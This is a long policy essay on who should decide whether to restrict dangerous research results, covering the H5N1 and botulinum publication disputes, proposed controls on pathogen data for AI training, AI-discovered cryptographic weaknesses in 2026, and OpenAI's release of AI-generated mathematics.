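In October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American public figures, and the government began spending billions of dollars on defences against biological attack. Some of the money paid for sequencing pathogens, which raised the question of whether to publish the results. A committee of scientists considered it in the National Research Council's *Seeking Security* (2004) and advised the government to change nothing. It gave three main reasons:

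- Openness speeds up defence. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, scientists needed to exchange data quickly, and nobody can predict which of them will need which data.
- Restriction would not work. A pathogen's genome takes up only a few megabytes, many copies already existed, and databases abroad could go on offering them.
- A sequence alone gives an attacker little. Misusing it takes considerable skill, and an attacker could also learn from the genomes of harmless organisms, so an effective ban would have to cover much of biology.

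Many participants in the committee's workshop first thought registering users would be a reasonable compromise. The committee rejected the idea because a determined attacker would get around it, and laboratories and drug companies feared that rivals could find out what they were working on. GISAID later persuaded thousands of scientists to register, so that fear was probably exaggerated, but its success doesn't show whether registration stops attackers.

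The committee accepted that the government should keep a few sequences secret, such as those from the anthrax investigation. It also admitted that data on some engineered organisms could help a terrorist. It proposed reviewing risky experiments before they began and, if a journal published one, releasing the sequence too. The proposal did not settle what to do when nobody had reviewed the experiment in time.

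### Publishing the 1918 influenza virus

The government had just announced a panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to advise on such questions. In 2005 the board reviewed two papers about the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed an estimated 50 million people. The papers completed the virus's genetic sequence and described how scientists had rebuilt the virus.

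*Science*, which was publishing one of them, had already consulted senior health officials, who favoured publication. At the last minute the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted that the board examine the work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*. The board unanimously endorsed publication. The journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, said he could and would have published it anyway, because a 1985 presidential directive allowed fundamental research to be published unless the government classified it.

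Fauci and Gerberding (2005), who headed two federal health agencies, defended the decision to publish in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*. They argued that the results would help scientists recognise dangerous changes in the bird flu then spreading in Asia, and that the techniques were already available to anyone with the means to use them. They weighed "certain benefits" against "theoretical risks", but the benefits were also a forecast, so the comparison was too favourable to publication. Paul Keim, who was on the board and later chaired it, came to wish that it had taken more time.

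No publicly known attack has used the sequence in the two decades since. That is reassuring, but biological attacks are so rare that it is not enough to establish whether the decision was wise.

### Two votes on bird flu

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed more than half of those known to have caught it. In 2006 a panel convened by the NIH called for research into how the virus might start spreading between people. The NIH then funded Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, who each produced a virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. The panel had paid close attention to laboratory safety but hardly discussed deliberate misuse, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. When the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity received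 the two manuscripts in October 2011, the researchers had already submitted them to journals, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference.

On 21 November the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports 23 votes, though Scientific American gives the number of voting members as 22. In *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* (Berns and Casadevall, 2012), board members explained that they had found the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude".

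The health department relayed the advice, which was not binding. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) promised that the government would set up secure access to the details for people with a legitimate need. The journals agreed to consider redaction only on that condition.

The government never set up that access. WHQR (2011) reported that Fouchier's institution had warned at the start that the data would be almost impossible to keep confidential when hundreds of researchers and governments needed it. In March 2012 Francis Collins, by then director of the NIH, told the board that export controls and freedom-of-information laws ruled out a quick solution. Selective release might also disrupt a new international agreement on sharing flu viruses, which had taken years to negotiate. Kenneth Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that no agency was willing to run the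 system.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought Fouchier's revised paper would not enable anyone to misuse the research soon, and that its details could improve surveillance. The minority thought it would enable misuse, and that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

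The health secretary and Collins accepted the board's advice in April, according to The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

The reversal was partly due to new information, such as the authors' clarification that the altered viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets. But David Relman, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, saw no new data that made the virus seem less dangerous. Keim and several others still preferred controlled access, which was no longer an option. Since the second vote was between publishing everything and publishing nothing, the majority's choice is poor evidence that full publication was the safest policy.

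### The botulinum sequence kept out of GenBank

In October 2013 Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported what seemed to be the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the available antitoxins did not stop the new type in the team's tests. Arnon asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to leave out the gene sequence, and the editors waived their rule that authors must deposit sequences in a public database. They wanted to warn other scientists promptly and planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed, according to the health reporter Helen Branswell.

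Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which a life-science journal had redacted a paper for security reasons (*Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research of concern*, 2013). All six had served on the federal board, and they praised the journal's prudence.

The California department told reporters that federal agencies had wanted the sequence withheld. It later retracted this, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014). In *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (Korch, 2014), a federal health official confirmed that the government had made no such recommendation. Federal officials had asked for the bacterium itself, to test antitoxins and vaccines against it. The CDC first requested it in 2011 and received it in January 2014.

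Other specialists could not get the sequence either. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked for at least part of it, which he said would help laboratories diagnose patients. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin doubted that the toxin was a new type but could not check without the sequence or the bacterium. The journal's editors said they had expected Arnon to share both with reputable scientists.

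After the CDC obtained the bacterium, its scientists and colleagues in Wisconsin found that an existing antitoxin worked, as CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service, reported in 2015. The threat was therefore smaller than it had seemed. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, suspected that the California team had used an older and weaker product. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the early results, published the sequence in December 2014. Because the California team had kept its sequence secret, others had to sequence the genome again.

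Arnon's initial caution was reasonable, since his tests suggested that doctors had no treatment. Even a reviewer who objected to publishing without the sequence agreed that releasing it immediately was too risky, and suggested delaying the whole paper for a year or two. The long delay in giving the CDC the bacterium is much harder to defend, because it held up the experiment that could show whether secrecy was necessary.

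### Why approved scientists could not see the details

Neither attempt at secrecy included a working way to share the withheld information. Eight months after the second bird flu vote, NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) still described a choice between open publication and severe restriction, such as classification. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* research points out that classifying the bird flu papers was hardly practical, because the scientists had done the work in unclassified laboratories.

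Yet the NIH had been giving approved scientists controlled access to human genomic data for years, and it could have reused the identity checks and user agreements. But a committee for bird flu would have had to judge who might be dangerous, rather than check volunteers' consent. It would also have had to comply with export law and satisfy countries that supplied viruses and expected to see the results. Officials could hardly have negotiated all this in a few months while two journals waited.

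The botulinum case should have been easier, because few laboratories needed the sequence and federal rules already let vetted scientists exchange the bacterium itself. Keim argued in a 2015 commentary that the department could have shared the sequence confidentially under a contract. He suggested that a third party with no stake in the research hold such data, or that secrecy end on a fixed date.

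A third party could have judged Rummel's and Johnson's requests on their merits. A fixed end date for withholding is riskier, because there may still be no treatment by then. It would be safer to require a review on that date and release the information unless the reviewers find a current reason to wait.

Researchers are still asking for such a system. In August 2026, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommended secure platforms with several levels of access and a record of who has used the data.

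### Openness and restraint

Supporters of openness expect benefits that include better surveillance and better vaccines, and the evidence for these benefits varies. They argue that health agencies can look for a dangerous change in a virus only if they know what to look for. The board's minority replied that viruses may evolve differently in nature than in a laboratory, so a published list of changes could even distract the people watching for dangerous ones. The majority thought the bird flu results could guide the choice of vaccine strains and the size of stockpiles, but the minority doubted that these benefits would come soon.

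The third benefit, independent checking, has the best support. Scientists outside California were able to correct an alarming claim about botulinum toxin only after obtaining the bacterium. But this mainly supports sharing with qualified laboratories, since the CDC did not need the sequence to be on a public website.

The case for withholding a paper begins with how much harm it could do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a paper adds a one in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, so publication would have to save more than 1,000 lives to be worthwhile. Nobody can measure either side of this comparison well, and the board called its assessments "informed but subjective judgments".

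Withholding a result also leaves open the choice to publish it later. Publication can't be undone, or as the board member Michael Osterholm put it, "You can't unring a bell." The 2004 committee used the same fact to argue for openness, because restricting genomes that people had already copied would achieve little. For a result that nobody has yet published, it is a reason for restraint, because the result can't be withheld after its first release.

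But secrecy does not last indefinitely. Other scientists may repeat the work, and a rejected author can try another journal. The National Academies paper mentions two manuscripts that journals rejected over sensitive details, one of which was published elsewhere. Delay can also do harm that later release cannot undo. If the new toxin had poisoned more people in 2012, doctors would not have known that they already had a treatment.

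The case for withholding details therefore depends largely on whether defenders need them or only the warning. The 2004 advice still seems right for most natural pathogens, whose genomes many laboratories use every day. For a rare result that would make an attack much easier, it would be better to publish the warning and give the details only to vetted laboratories, provided the arrangements for sharing them already exist.

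### Were the decision-makers independent?

The NIH paid for both bird flu studies and managed the board that reviewed them. The 2004 committee had warned that NIH management might limit the board's view of security questions. Many board members also depended on NIH grants. Michael Imperiale, who favoured publishing both papers, admitted that he had thought about offending the agency, but said he followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases and sat on the board without a vote, called the idea that the agency would take revenge "preposterous".

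The first vote is evidence against simple favouritism, since every member supported redacting research that the NIH had funded. The second meeting is more troubling. Osterholm complained that its presentations were one-sided and designed to favour publication. The NIH replied that it had planned the agenda to make the review as rigorous as possible, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. Even if that is true, the NIH had an interest in the outcome and should not have organised the meeting.

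The board could only advise, so authors and editors made the final decision. In 2005 the health department asked another journal not to publish a study of how terrorists might poison the milk supply, and the journal published it anyway. In a survey that Holtcamp describes, only 7.7% of the 155 life-science journals that responded had a written policy on dual-use research.

Authors usually gain from publishing, but they can also gain from secrecy if it keeps rivals away from a discovery. Keim warned against withholding material for "personal, professional or commercial motives". There is no proof that Arnon had such motives, and an army scientist who knew him believed he was sincerely worried about an attack. If someone independent had held the information, Arnon's motives would not have mattered.

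In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who served on the board, proposes replacing it with a presidential commission that has its own staff and budget. She would limit the role of any agency that had funded the research under discussion. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but she doesn't say how to enforce the commission's advice.

Since 2012 the US government has tried to catch risky projects before it funds them. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that these policies, through the 2024 version, applied only to government-funded research. Covering a company that pays for its own experiments would take new regulations or a new law.

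## Which AI training data and AI results should be restricted, and who should decide?

The bird flu and botulinum disputes were about what people might learn from a scientific paper. AI makes the problem larger because a model trained on many harmless-looking datasets may learn to predict or design things that none of them describes. AI systems also produce risky results themselves, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were withholding some.

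### Why developers left out viral data

Two groups of developers have already restricted their own training data. Alex Rives's team, which built the protein-generating model ESM3 after leaving Meta, excluded viral proteins. Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained on about nine trillion bases from across the living world, but its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

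Excluding viral data from training left ESM3 scoring noticeably lower on tests involving viruses and Evo 2 poor at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses that infect people, according to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026). Later training can restore some of the missing ability, so *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) considers data exclusion insufficient by itself.

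Leaving viruses out of the training data also makes models less useful for medicine. Chan and colleagues note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used protein models to predict how the virus might change and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. They also write that no published study has yet shown an AI system designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory, though models have designed working viruses that infect only bacteria. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 gave up some usefulness to guard against a harm that nobody has yet demonstrated. That may well be the right choice for a harm as large as a pandemic, but they made it on their own, and a competitor could decide otherwise and download the same viral data from a public repository.

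In 2025 more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on such data at a meeting in Asilomar, California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering 50 years earlier. Bloomfield and colleagues then outlined possible controls, and a companion article in *Science* presented the case for them to a wider audience.

### Five Biosecurity Data Levels

The proposal sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from the data. The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated.

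| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most of biology | None, though a host may monitor use |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs of use and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals infect new hosts, survive outside them or escape detection | Accredited identity, hardware keys and hidden marks that help trace leaks |
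| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, on a secure platform |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the known forms | Screening of users beforehand, on a secure platform with extra checks such as facial recognition |

Levels 1 and 2 are roughly a stricter form of registered access. Levels 3 and 4 resemble the NIH's controlled access to human genomes, combined with a trusted research environment. Developers would run their training software inside that environment instead of downloading the data. For the most hazardous data, they also could not take out the trained model's weights, much as the NIH restricts models trained on its controlled genomes.

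The higher levels mostly cover functional data, which measure what a virus does, such as how tightly its proteins bind to human cells. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs these measurements to predict dangerous properties well, because a genome alone gives little information about how a virus will behave in a body.

The borders between levels are vague. An experiment on how well antibodies bind to a virus could belong at level 3 or level 4, depending on whether the virus's family is likely only to infect people or also to cause a pandemic. Virologists could disagree about that for many families. The proposal acknowledges this problem and leaves a new body to decide which viral families, types of data and quantities belong at each level.

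### The Pathogen Data Board

The US Congress would create that body, an independent Pathogen Data Board made up of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write the rules, revisit them regularly and review the most worrying experiments itself.

Suppose a university laboratory plans to measure how mutations affect a virus's resistance to a drug. The lead scientist would classify the data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. A university or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. An independent body would hear any appeal from the scientist, as tribunals do for some Environmental Protection Agency decisions.

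Each of these steps addresses a known failure. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the Santa Cruz cancer team's long waits for NIH data as a reason for deadlines, and they want a neutral board because the NIH has often overseen research it also funded. The rules would also bind companies that fund their own work, which American policy on dual-use research has never done. But Bloomfield and colleagues don't say how many days a committee would have, which matters because a guarantee of 30 days would be a real improvement on the NIH's system and six months would not.

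If Congress is slow to act, the NIH or similar agencies abroad could issue the first version of the rules, but that would bring back the NIH's conflict of interest and probably leave out private companies again.

The proposed controls would apply only to newly created data, so everything now in GenBank would stay open. This is sensible, because people have already copied those records. But developers could still train models on decades of viral sequences, so restricting new sequences at level 1 would make little difference for years.

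The other exception lifts the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant, continuing outbreak, so that scientists can share data in real time. But during an outbreak, laboratories quickly produce the kind of functional data that the proposal places at levels 3 and 4. Under this exception, measurements of how coronavirus mutations evade antibodies would have been open in 2021 and stayed open. The Board could reduce this risk by opening sequences automatically and functional data only on request, with a decision within a day or two. The proposal also does not specify who would declare when an outbreak begins and ends.

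### Should predicted viral structures be at level 1?

Level 1 includes the structures of proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes, whether determined by experiment or predicted from a sequence. The AlphaFold Database already provides open access to hundreds of thousands of such predictions, which would stay open as existing data. An equally good prediction made after the rules took effect would require managed access.

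This restriction would probably achieve little, because an attacker who has the sequence and a copy of AlphaFold 2 could make the prediction again with some computing time. It would be a greater burden on EMBL-EBI, which would have to add logins and usage logs to part of a collection that is now open to anyone, and change a licence that lets anyone repost the files. EMBL-EBI would also need to decide whether a prediction counts as new when UniProt corrects a sequence and the database replaces the old file. Vaccine researchers would have to go through the extra steps too.

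There is also little evidence for including predicted structures. Bloomfield and colleagues support this entry with the ESM3 result, but the ESM3 team removed viral proteins altogether, so the result does not show how much a model gains from predicted structures when it can already train on the sequences they were predicted from.

A better rule would restrict a computed result only if users could not easily calculate it from open data. Most predicted viral structures would then move to level 0. Very large calculations might be an exception, since few people can afford to repeat them. Laboratory measurements could stay at the higher levels, because reproducing them takes a laboratory, the virus or parts of it, and months of skilled work.

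### Would the controls work?

According to the summary in *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), the National Academies' report on AI in the life sciences instead recommended treating public biological databases as strategic assets, investing in them and watching for new datasets that might give models worrying abilities, without restricting data broadly. The report's main example of the benefits of openness is AlphaFold, which depended on the Protein Data Bank.

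Both sides agree that data limit what biological models can do. According to the summary, public databases hold millions of viral sequences, but few come with measurements of how infectious the virus is or how it evades immunity. Supporters of monitoring find this reassuring because a new dataset of such measurements would give warning of new abilities. But the warning comes too late if the dataset is already public. Monitoring is therefore reasonable for sequences, which are plentiful and already open, but weak for a large new set of measurements on a potential pandemic virus.

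Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that data are easier to control than models. Many people can write software and rent computers, while producing biological data takes money and expertise. Control of the models is already weakening. Chan and colleagues report that about six in ten of the potentially dangerous biological tools in one analysis were fully open source. Tight control of a few datasets might let developers release models more freely, because fewer people would have the data to retrain them for harmful uses.

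The proposal's weakest point may be its central assumption about functional data. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn dangerous properties this way, restricting the measurements would prevent little, and the levels would need revision. They ask for experiments that add or remove datasets and measure the effect on a model. These experiments should come before any permanent law, though a temporary rule for level 4 could come sooner because it would affect so few laboratories.

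They also acknowledge the technology's limits. Marks hidden in genetic data may not survive editing. Software that looks for suspicious downloads lacks good records of normal behaviour, so it could raise many false alarms. Letting researchers work with sensitive data without seeing it "may be very difficult or impossible". The secure platforms would also need enough computing power to train large models, which is expensive. The proposal relies on Congress to pay for setting up a platform and on user fees to help run it.

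The National Research Council's committee had already raised the problem of foreign databases in 2004. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their system can last only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. That is a lot to expect, given how long governments have argued over sharing pathogens under the Pandemic Agreement. An American rule could still delay the spread of data that only American laboratories have produced.

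### How IBBIS shares a Microsoft study's sensitive data

The levels are only a proposal, but one host already controls access to sensitive AI results. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft published a study in *Science* on whether companies that make DNA to order could recognise AI-designed proteins of concern when screening orders. Microsoft had alerted the US government and the makers of the screening software so they could make improvements before the paper appeared.

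Some of the study's data and software could help a person with bad intentions, so the team left them out of the public paper. It gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation based in Geneva. According to Microsoft, access works as follows:

- IBBIS holds the material in several tiers, according to how hazardous it is.
- Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for.
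- A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request.
- Approved users sign an agreement suited to the tier, including a promise not to pass the material on.
- IBBIS can release material when the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS has to close.

Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing and distributing the material indefinitely.

This is close to the neutral third party that Paul Keim suggested after the botulinum dispute. Unlike the access the US government promised in the bird flu case, this arrangement existed when the paper came out, so readers who doubted the results could apply to it.

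IBBIS is not wholly independent of Microsoft, whose data it holds, because Microsoft's team chose it and the company paid for the service. Its committee has less reason than that team to refuse a critic, but applicants who think they were refused unfairly need someone else to appeal to, and Microsoft did not mention appeals in its announcement. IBBIS could easily fix this by naming two or three outside experts to reconsider refusals, and by publishing how many requests it receives, approves and rejects.

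### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and most websites. It relies on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a practical amount of time, so a faster way to solve one of them can put many systems at risk at once.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) does not name the algorithms, and the companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the middle of 2027,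 years earlier than they had planned.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation about unexpectedly fast progress. The NSA and two other agencies did not tell the public until 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The same day, the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to change their encryption faster.

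Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, but would not name the algorithms. He said questions about why the details were secret were "for NSA", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The companies describe "close consultation" with the government on what to disclose and when. These remarks suggest that the NSA had a large say in the decision, though neither side has explained who would have decided if they had disagreed.

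Anthropic publishes some of the weaknesses it finds. In July 2026 it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that neither attack affected any system in use. In November it found a theoretical weakness in two of the post-quantum algorithms. Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When* (2026) describes how Anthropic first shared this weakness privately. Anthropic published it on 30 November. Independent cryptographers judged that attack impractical. Anthropic therefore seems to publish weaknesses unless somebody might use them against a working system.

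That rule is defensible, and secrecy has a clearer purpose here than it did for bird flu, because companies can replace an algorithm but nobody can replace the human immune system. Once companies have replaced the algorithm, the weakness matters much less, though someone who has recorded old encrypted messages might still be able to read them.

### What the silence cost

Because the companies and agencies said so little, rumours spread that RSA or elliptic-curve encryption, which protect much of the internet, had been broken and that banks would be exposed within weeks. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that the public still does not know whether the discoveries break any algorithm or only weaken the assumptions behind it. Many people also confused the secret discoveries with the post-quantum paper that Anthropic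 had published the same week.

According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), cryptocurrency prices plunged and even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. The companies and the administration then issued coordinated statements on 5 December to calm the public, and a US official told people they did not need to hoard food. Much of this alarm was avoidable, because a short statement on 2 December could have distinguished the two discoveries without revealing how either one worked.

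Whether to name the affected algorithms is a harder decision. A hospital with a limited budget would like to know which of its systems to replace first. But publishing the names would also show rival laboratories and foreign governments which algorithms to examine with their own AI systems, and that may be most of the help they need. Finding a weakness known to exist somewhere in an algorithm used to take years of expert work, but with current models it might take weeks. For now, it seems reasonable to withhold the names and tell everyone to move to the new standards, since most organisations would get the same advice either way.

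### Restricting the research as well as the results

The NSA also told the companies to halt the research itself, according to Wheatley (2026) in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*. VandeHei wrote on 6 December that it was unclear whether all of them had complied, and mentioned a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the work. The next day, Constantin (2026) relayed in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused the research.

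The NSA is considering formal rules that could require security clearances for sensitive work, give the agency a first look at findings, and limit how far commercial AI users can search for weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

Opponents of restrictions argue that people trust encryption because it has survived attempts to break it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser makes this case in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), and the companies cite her view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Castro (2026) warns in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

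The fear of theft is a good reason to guard the results closely, as the companies say they now do, but a much weaker reason to stop looking for weaknesses. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, so others probably will too, and an attacker would not warn anyone. A clearance requirement would also shut out many capable cryptographers who are not American citizens.

### Who decided, and who could appeal?

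The three arrangements differ most in what an outsider can do about a refusal.

| | Pathogen Data Board (proposed) | Microsoft study | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to restrict | Scientists and committees, under the Board's rules | The research team, with the journal's agreement | Anthropic and OpenAI, with the US government |
| Who knew first | Not applicable | The US government and makers of screening software | US agencies, which also told Britain |
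| How an outsider gets access | Meets the controls for that level | Applies to IBBIS | No public procedure |
| Who hears an appeal | An independent body | Nobody announced | Nobody announced |
| When the restriction ends | During an outbreak, or when the Board changes its rules | When the risk has fallen | No date announced |

The cryptography case has the fewest safeguards and affects the most people. It also gives great influence to the NSA, which has mixed interests because it both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. A weakness that nobody else knows about could be useful to it. There is no sign that the NSA delayed its warning for that reason, and VandeHei reports that it went public sooner than the companies expected. But outsiders cannot check whether the NSA delayed, just as they could not check whether the NIH's stake in the bird flu studies influenced their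 review.

In late November, 21 cryptographers formed an independent advisory body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, to assess claimed breakthroughs (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). The group will also advise on responsible disclosure and on communicating with those affected, according to CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks*. Because it can only advise, its influence depends on whether companies and agencies choose to show it unpublished results.

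The government could give a few such experts confidential access and let them hear appeals. A bank might ask whether a particular system needs urgent replacement, and the experts could answer yes or no without revealing the method. They could also review on a fixed date whether the method should stay secret. Mid-2027 would make sense, since Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have replaced their own encryption by then and will know how hard the change was.

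## What happened when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts at once?

Anthropic and OpenAI kept their cryptographic discoveries secret because someone might use them in an attack. Few mathematical proofs carry that risk, and in 2026 OpenAI published hundreds. Many mathematicians objected that the company had left out credit for earlier work and kept both the papers and the model that wrote them under its own control.

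### Ten results in August

Around 1 August 2026, OpenAI released ten results that each solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an unreleased version of its Astra model had found the arguments for roughly $2,000 in total. Staff prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized every argument in Lean. All ten count as proved because a computer has checked every step.

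One result lowers the known limit on how densely balls can fill a space with a thousand or more dimensions. Another concerns groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. Mathematicians had long wondered whether simpler groups can closely approximate every group, and the model showed that at least one group is an exception.

Within days, specialists recognised earlier ideas in both proofs. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University traced the main argument in the proof about balls to a 2016 paper he had written with a collaborator, Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. The manuscript presented the argument as original. The key step in the proof about groups combined ideas from 2016 and 2019 papers that Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology had co-written.

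The complaint about the group theory manuscript was mainly about publicity. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier work in the manuscript. But the company's announcement said the problems had gone at least a decade without progress on the main result, wording that OpenAI later changed. Miller's complaint is more serious because it concerns the manuscript itself, and he sees signs of research misconduct. Carelessness seems at least as likely, since a model can reproduce an idea from its training data without anyone at the company recognising it. In either case, Miller went without credit, which a literature search could have prevented.

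Lean could not have caught this, because it checks whether an argument is valid, not who thought of it first. Mathematicians had already raised the problem in June in the Leiden Declaration, which grew out of a 2025 workshop in the Netherlands. Its recommendations for researchers include disclosing AI use, taking responsibility for correctness and citing earlier work properly, according to the London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). In August, OpenAI mentioned the declaration respectfully and took responsibility for the proofs' correctness, but argued that naming a human author would misrepresent how they were produced. That is honest, but a human author would normally know the field's earlier papers. Without one, the company has to ask someone else to look for them.

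### An independent advisory group

On 28 August OpenAI began training a new internal model. By 21 September the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The company announced that it had many results but gave no details, so mathematicians working on an open problem might not know whether the model had already solved it.

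By then, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had signed an open letter called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They feared that AI companies' race to solve problems was undermining the purpose of mathematical research, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*.

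OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and invited others to join. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, all Fields medallists. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group. Members take no payment and offer advice to any AI company whose models could have a large effect on mathematics, as AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* explains.

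The group asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. It published its advice on 29 September in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The paper first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models altogether, then advises those that continue. It recommends that a mathematician who fully understands a result publish it in the usual way, with a preprint, a journal submission and talks. Most of the recommendations concern papers that nobody understands yet.

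For those papers, AGMAI wanted the company to release the results as soon as possible, through a repository that no AI company controls. It also wanted a count of similar problems the model had failed to solve, because solving 100 of 200 problems means something different from solving 100 of 10,000.

AGMAI also asked companies to pay for the work of understanding the proofs, but did not want them to direct it. Existing nonprofit institutions would decide who received the money. Otherwise a company could steer mathematicians towards the results that make its model look best.

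### The release of 6 October

A week later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share files. The manuscripts were in 372 groups of related results. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

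Four days after the collection's release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined it in *On mass-produced math* (2026). They report that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. They very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

The manuscript that attracted the most attention concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis places them all on its centre line. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edges. The model's 199-page paper excludes them from an eighth of the strip on each side. The collection includes a complete Lean proof, and an outsider has replicated the check. Human experts have also worked through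 the argument, and one called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

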